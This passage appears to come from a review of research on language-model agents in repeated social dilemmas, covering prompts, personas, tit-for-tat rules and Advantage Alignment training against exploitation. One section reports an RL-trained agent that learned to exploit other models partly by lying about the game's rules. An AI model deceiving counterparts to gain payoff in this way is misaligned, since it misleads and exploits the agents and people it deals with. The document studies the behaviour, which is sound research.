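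None of the public-goods or collective-risk experiments described here grouped language models with a player that withheld its contribution on a schedule, so the claim that such a player could exploit them is an inference. In the four-player example, a player who free rides every fourth round averages 35 tokens if the others never respond, while the others average 30 each instead of 32. Models that contribute steadily, as Llama 3.3 did, could plausibly be exploited this way, but Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna might well contribute less in response. The loss is small enough that the other agents could mistake the free riding for an occasional error, and in the seven-player experiment the changing labels would have kept them from noticing that the same player was responsible each time.

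## Whether prompting restores reciprocity

A company whose agent forgives too much will probably try changing the prompt first, since this doesn't require retraining the model. A successful prompt makes the agent cooperate less with partners who defect while it keeps cooperating with partners who cooperate. A fall in overall cooperation isn't enough to show this, because it could also come from an agent that defects against everyone. With the usual payoffs, a partner who always cooperates should still earn about 3 points a round, and a partner who defects should earn less.

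### One-sentence goals

Pal and colleagues repeated their main experiment with nine sentences added to the prompt, one at a time. Four were competitive, four were cooperative, and "Play like a pro" was neutral.

Each cell below gives the scores per round that two kinds of partner would earn in a very long game, as implied by the models' answers. The first score is for a partner who always cooperates, and the second is for one who always defects.

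| Added sentence | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.00 / 3.00 | 3.00 / 2.18 | 3.00 / 1.00 | 3.00 / 3.00 | 3.00 / 2.72 |
| "Try to get more points than the other agent" | 0 / 1.00 | 0 / 1.00 | 0 / 1.00 | 0 / 1.00 | 3.00 / 1.08 |
| "Exploit the other agent as much as possible" | 0 / 1.00 | 0 / 1.00 | 0 / 1.00 | 0 / 1.00 | 0 / 1.00 |
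| "Maximize your own number of points" | 0 / 1.00 | 0 / 1.00 | 0 / 1.00 | 3.00 / 2.73 | 3.00 / 1.00 |
| "Think about winning" | 0 / 1.00 | 0 / 1.15 | 0 / 1.00 | 3.00 / 2.10 | 3.00 / 1.00 |
| "Play like a pro" | 3.00 / 3.00 | 3.00 / 1.97 | 2.94 / 1.43 | 3.00 / 2.98 | 3.00 / 1.00 |
| "Accumulate many points, but do not exploit" | 3.00 / 5.00 | 3.00 / 3.04 | 3.00 / 5.00 | 3.00 / 3.86 | 3.00 / 3.08 |
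| "Maximize your points, keep in mind the other's welfare" | 3.00 / 3.00 | 3.00 / 4.33 | 3.00 / 3.70 | 3.00 / 3.00 | 3.00 / 3.00 |
| "Think about fair outcomes" | 3.00 / 3.00 | 3.00 / 4.85 | 3.00 / 3.06 | 3.00 / 3.02 | 3.00 / 3.00 |
| "Be a saint" | 3.00 / 5.00 | 3.00 / 5.00 | 3.00 / 5.00 | 3.00 / 5.00 | 3.00 / 3.00 |

The instruction "Maximize your own number of points" made Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o defect almost always. After mutual cooperation, Gemini still cooperated in 12 of 50 answers and GPT-4o in 15, but neither would ever reach mutual cooperation, because both opened with defection and kept defecting after every other outcome. A partner who always cooperates would earn nothing from any of the three models, so the instruction does not restore reciprocity.

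The extra sentence also fails to achieve its own goal. The basic prompt already told the models that their reward was their total over all rounds, so the sentence didn't change the goal. A model that always defects averages about 1 point a round against a tit-for-tat player, when it could have earned 3 by cooperating.

The same sentence worked on Llama 3.3. After Llama had cooperated and its partner had defected (CD), its cooperation fell from 13 of 50 answers to none, while it continued to cooperate after mutual cooperation. A constant defector's score fell from 2.72 to 1.00. But Llama also stopped returning to cooperation after it had defected (DC and DD), so it now played grim trigger, and one mistake by either side would end cooperation for good. GPT-5 changed less, and "Think about winning" had the larger effect on it, reducing a constant defector's score from 3.00 to 2.10.

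Llama's improvement may have little to do with the meaning of the sentence, since almost any extra sentence seems to have removed its leniency. It cooperated after CD in at most 4 of 50 answers with any of the nine sentences, and in none with "Be a saint" or "Think about fair outcomes". It also never cooperated after CD when the added sentence only gave the probability of the game ending after each round, at any of the four probabilities Pal and colleagues tried.

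The competitive sentences also had little excess forgiveness to correct, since none of the five models forgave excessively with the basic prompt. Llama did so only when the prompt described two past rounds, and Pal and colleagues didn't add any of their nine sentences to that version.

The cooperative sentences preserved cooperation with cooperators but often made defection profitable. A constant defector would earn more than 3 points in 14 of the 20 combinations of sentence and model, though only slightly more in four of them. "Accumulate many points, but do not exploit" turned Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o into unconditional cooperators, although an agent can avoid exploiting others without letting them exploit it. With "Think about fair outcomes", Gemini cooperated after CD in 48 of 50 answers, which it had never done without the sentence. A company that adds a line about fairness to an agent's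 prompt could therefore make the agent too forgiving of repeated defectors.

### Reminding the model about later rounds

A model told to maximize its points may defect because it considers only the current round. Jung and colleagues found this in the written reasoning of Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model. In one example, the model used p for the chance that its opponent would cooperate. It calculated that it could expect 3p points from cooperating and 4p + 1 from defecting. Because 4p + 1 is larger for every p, it chose to defect. The calculation is correct for one round but leaves out how the opponent will respond in the next.

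Jung and colleagues therefore added a reminder that the best move in a single round may not lead to the highest total score. They tested it on Qwen3-8B and the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B against the same two extortionate and two generous programs. The table shows how much more each model cooperated with the generous programs, and how far its cooperation dropped after exploitation.

| Model | Generous minus extortionate, no reminder | With reminder | Drop after exploitation, no reminder | With reminder |
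|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +0.53 | +0.80 | +0.93 | +0.91 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.12 | −0.10 | −0.28 | −0.18 |

These figures come from the paper's appendix. The summary table in the main text is misleading because it compares group averages without the reminder to a single model's results with the reminder. Reasoning models appear to improve from +0.29 to +0.80, but the first figure averages three models and the second is for Qwen3-8B alone. Instruction-tuned models appear to get worse, from −0.03 to −0.10, but the second figure is for Llama alone, and Llama improved slightly with the reminder.

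The reminder passes the test for Qwen3-8B. A difference of 0.80 means that the model cooperated with the generous programs at least 80% of the time and with the extortioners at most 20% of the time. The gain came from steadier cooperation with the generous programs, since cooperation with the extortioners collapsed quickly with or without the reminder. So the reminder made a harsh model more cooperative with good partners, which is different from making a lenient model firmer. Llama 3.1 8B needed to become firmer, but it still cooperated more after being exploited than after mutual cooperation.

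The one-round calculation also happens to give the right answer against a periodic defector. A reminder to think about later rounds might lead a model to invest in a partner that will never reciprocate.

### Telling the model about its partner

GPT-4's refusal to forgive the program for a single defection depended on how the prompt described the partner. When Akata and colleagues added to the prompt that the other player could sometimes make mistakes, GPT-4 retaliated once and started cooperating again in round 3. If it cooperated for the rest of the game, each side would have finished with 74 points, instead of 90 for GPT-4 and 10 for the program.

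Akata and colleagues also told GPT-4 that the program would defect once and cooperate otherwise. GPT-4 then defected in all ten rounds and earned 95 points, the maximum. A model that knows a periodic defector's schedule may therefore need no further instruction, although in practice no opponent would announce it.

The hint about mistakes has a weakness, since a deliberate defector can also claim to have made a mistake. Akata and colleagues tested the hint only with a partner that went back to cooperating. The result shows that GPT-4 could become more forgiving when forgiveness was useful, but not that it would still punish a partner who kept defecting.

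Their other intervention was to have GPT-4 predict its partner's move before choosing its own. They tested this in the battle of the sexes, a game in which two players gain by choosing the same option but each prefers a different one. GPT-4's partner alternated between the two options. When the researchers asked for predictions during the game, GPT-4 predicted the pattern correctly from round 5 but kept choosing its preferred option. When it had to predict before choosing, it began to alternate from round 6.

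The same request might help against an alternator in the prisoner's dilemma, where a player also has to notice a two-round pattern and act on it. Das and Dube's reasoning model similarly identified constant defectors long before it gave defection a high probability. But GPT-4 had to follow its partner's pattern in the battle of the sexes, whereas against an alternator it would have to defect in every round, even when it predicts cooperation.

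General requests to reason have worked less well. Fontana and colleagues reported that asking their models to reason step by step made no real difference. Li and Shirado, in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, tried step-by-step reasoning and reflection with GPT-4o in a public-goods game, then compared models with and without built-in reasoning in six games of cooperation and punishment. The reasoning models cooperated less and enforced norms less, and groups with more of them had lower collective gains. This looks more like a shift towards general self-interest than reciprocity, because a reciprocator would cooperate less with free riders but still enforce norms.

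### Personas

A persona describes the kind of player the model should be, and often the description alone suggests how to treat everyone. Phelps and Russell (2025) tested how personas affect GPT-3.5 in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and in the dictator game, where one player decides how to divide a sum. According to Pal and colleagues, the study used 15 personas in five groups (altruistic, cooperative, control, selfish and competitive). Examples include a community organizer who believes in collective action and a ruthless equities trader. Combining each persona with 30 random variations in details such as the names of the actions gave 450 simulated participants.

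Each participant played against four programs: always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat and suspicious tit-for-tat, which opens with a defection. Cooperation was highest with the altruistic personas, followed by the cooperative, control, selfish and competitive ones. With the altruistic and cooperative personas, GPT-3.5 also responded to what its opponent did. A friendly persona therefore didn't necessarily make it cooperate unconditionally, whereas "Be a saint" had that effect on four of Pal and colleagues' five models. The summary doesn't give the size of the drop in cooperation against the constant defector, so the defector might still have come out ahead.

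The prompt showed only the last round, so GPT-3.5 could not tell a single defection from repeated defection. Suspicious tit-for-tat comes closest to an alternator. It takes turns defecting with the model if the model also copies its opponent's last move, but it defects only once if the model cooperates throughout.

Jung and colleagues used a more detailed persona called a "resilient cooperator". They instructed the model to cooperate by default, treat occasional defections as noise, respond to a defection mildly, for example by defecting once, and then try to restore cooperation. These instructions in effect describe generous tit-for-tat in ordinary language.

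The study gave the persona to none, two or all of the players in groups of five copies of the same model. Every pair in a group played ten-round games. Players with the persona cooperated less when the other three lacked it than when everyone had it. The difference was 3.5 percentage points for Qwen3-8B, 5.7 for Llama 3.1 8B, 12.1 for Olmo-3-7B-Think, 19.0 for DeepSeek's model and 23.5 for Gemma 3 12B. This is consistent with reciprocity, because the persona made players cooperate more with partners who shared it. But the study doesn't report how often players with the persona cooperated right after a defection, so these drops don't show whether a partner would gain by defecting against them.

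Among the players without the persona, copies of Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek's model cooperated 14 and 12 points more when the group had two resilient cooperators than when it had none. Olmo hardly changed. Copies of Llama and Gemma cooperated about 12 and 9 points less. They may have been taking advantage of the tolerant players, but Jung and colleagues don't report the scores that would confirm this.

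### Giving the model a rule

The most direct approach is to tell the model which strategy to play. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) told an untrained model to play tit-for-tat, explained the rule move by move and stressed that following it was crucial. They used this prompted model as a baseline for their trained agents in three games of ten rounds.

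In the prisoner's dilemma, the prompted model played much like tit-for-tat. In the other two games, players propose how to divide items that they value differently, and a tit-for-tat prompt first has to define cooperating and defecting. The prompts defined both but didn't produce robust cooperation. This failure matters more than the success in the prisoner's dilemma, because most real negotiations are closer to dividing items than to choosing between two letters.

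Piche and colleagues report the average scores of the prompted model, not the share of moves that followed the rule. In the prisoner's dilemma, a simple calculation shows how much compliance is enough. Suppose that the model makes the wrong move with probability e, whatever its partner has just done. A partner who always cooperates then averages 3(1 − e) points a round. Each time the partner defects and then returns to cooperation, it collects on average 5 − 4e points in the first round and 3e in the second. This is no better than cooperating in both rounds if

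5 − e ≤ 6(1 − e), which simplifies to e ≤ 1/5.

Constant defection yields 1 + 4e, which is worse than cooperating for any e up to 2/7. So a model that follows the rule in at least 80% of rounds gives its partner no reason to defect in a long game, whether periodically or constantly.

Imperfect compliance would still lower scores when two agents prompted to play tit-for-tat meet, since errors reduce two tit-for-tat players to 2.25 points a round. Prompting them to play generous tit-for-tat instead would avoid much of this loss.

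A model can also write the whole strategy before the game starts. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to describe strategies with an aggressive, neutral or cooperative attitude, and the models then turned the descriptions into code. According to Pal and colleagues' summary, the strategies competed in simulated populations in which high scorers spread, and aggressive strategies seldom took over. Asking for a cooperative attitude added little, because the neutral prompt produced similar behaviour.

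Other changes in wording had a larger effect. When the prompt used the language of game theory, GPT-4o wrote more effective aggressive strategies than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. Random errors in the moves exposed weaknesses in Claude's strategies and led to more mutual defection, though some prompts improved Claude's results.

Strategies written as code are easier to check for exploitability than a model that decides afresh each round. The code doesn't change during the game, and a company can test it thousands of times against alternators and other periodic defectors before using it. A model's behaviour may change as the record of the game grows, as Llama 2's did.

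### Training instead of prompting

Piche and colleagues mainly studied training. They first used ordinary reinforcement learning, having copies of a model play each other and reinforcing whatever earned each copy more points. Qwen, Llama and Gemma models all learned to defect in all three games, even when they had started out fairly cooperative.

They then used Advantage Alignment, a method that changes how strongly training reinforces each move. For a move in round t, the weight is

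A₁(t) + β γ A₂(t) × Σ γ^(t−k) A₁(k), summed over all earlier rounds k.

A₁(t) measures how much better than usual the agent's score turned out from round t onward, and A₂(t) measures the same for its partner. The sum measures how well the agent has done in earlier rounds, with recent rounds counting more because γ is below 1. β scales the second term. That term reinforces moves that help the partner if the agent has been doing well, and moves that hurt the partner if the agent has been doing badly and the sum is negative, so the agent learns to be good to partners who have treated it well.

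In the prisoner's dilemma, agents trained this way averaged 2.96 points a round with each other. With β set to zero, every run ended in mutual defection at 1 point a round. The trained agents cooperated with a program that always cooperated and lost only the first round to one that always defected.

The hardest of the three games, Trust-and-Split, distinguishes reciprocity from general kindness. Two players divide ten coins. Each privately holds rock, paper or scissors, and each coin is worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. The players exchange messages, propose a division and then see each other's hands and proposals. Both do best in the long run if they are honest and give the coins to whoever values them more.

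| What training rewarded | Average with a copy | Against a greedy agent | Greedy agent's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own points | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Both players' points added together | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

The greedy agent is in the first row. Agents trained on the combined score cooperated almost fully with each other, but a greedy partner took most of the value and earned slightly more than it could have by cooperating. Against Advantage Alignment agents, the greedy partner got only 30.0, well below the 41.6 that these agents averaged when paired with each other. Selfish and altruistic rewards led to much the same failures as Pal and colleagues' selfish and altruistic sentences. Neither goal makes an agent's behaviour depend on its partner's.

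Piche and colleagues also used ordinary reinforcement learning to train Qwen 2.5 7B to exploit two OpenAI models, the open model GPT-OSS-120B and, in a separate run, GPT-5 nano. Both opponents were set to low reasoning effort. The agent began to come out ahead after about 50 training steps against GPT-OSS-120B and about 150 against GPT-5 nano, and its lead kept growing. The GPT-5 nano result comes from a single run.

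The trained agent sometimes lied about the rules. For example, it claimed that scissors beat rock and that it therefore deserved more of the coins, and its opponents accepted this. They saw the hands and proposals after every round, so they had opportunities to retaliate. But a model that believes the lie may not realize that its partner has cheated, so the result is as much evidence of gullibility as of excess forgiveness.

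When Piche and colleagues trained a new agent against fixed Advantage Alignment agents, the new agent couldn't exploit them and learned to cooperate. This is a demanding test because the new agent could try any pattern of defection, though it might have missed a profitable one.

Training is also less reliable and takes more computing time than these results suggest. Two of the eight runs ended in greedy play. When the method was applied to Olmo 3 7B without further tuning, it failed in all three runs, and the model produced malformed output. Each run took about 6 hours on a high-end graphics processor for the prisoner's dilemma and 48 hours for Trust-and-Split. A company that uses a model through a provider's interface usually can't train it this way.

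### Prompts against periodic defectors

None of these studies tested a prompt against a partner that defects on a fixed, repeating schedule. The partner in Akata and colleagues' study defected once, Phelps and Russell used constant and reactive programs, and the programs in Jung and colleagues' main test reacted to every move.

Pal and colleagues' answers are enough to calculate what an alternator would earn, assuming that the models would respond to the tenth defection as they did to the first. Against Llama 3.3, it would average 2.87 points a round with the basic prompt and 0.50 with "Maximize your own number of points". Against GPT-5, it would average 2.34 with the basic prompt, 2.11 with the same added sentence and 1.57 with "Think about winning". In 10 of the 20 combinations with a cooperative sentence, it would average more than 3 points, and up to 4 when the model cooperates unconditionally.

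Prompting can therefore make some models reciprocate, but none of the models it worked on was clearly too forgiving to begin with. Llama 3.3 and GPT-5 were already within the limit before Pal and colleagues' sentences made them firmer, and Qwen3-8B needed to cooperate more. The selfish sentences made Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o defect generally rather than reciprocate.

Instructions about mistakes are also most likely to go wrong when a partner defects periodically. The resilient-cooperator persona allows a model either to answer each defection with one of its own or to dismiss it as noise. A partner who defects every tenth round would average 2.9 points a round in the first case and 3.2 in the second.
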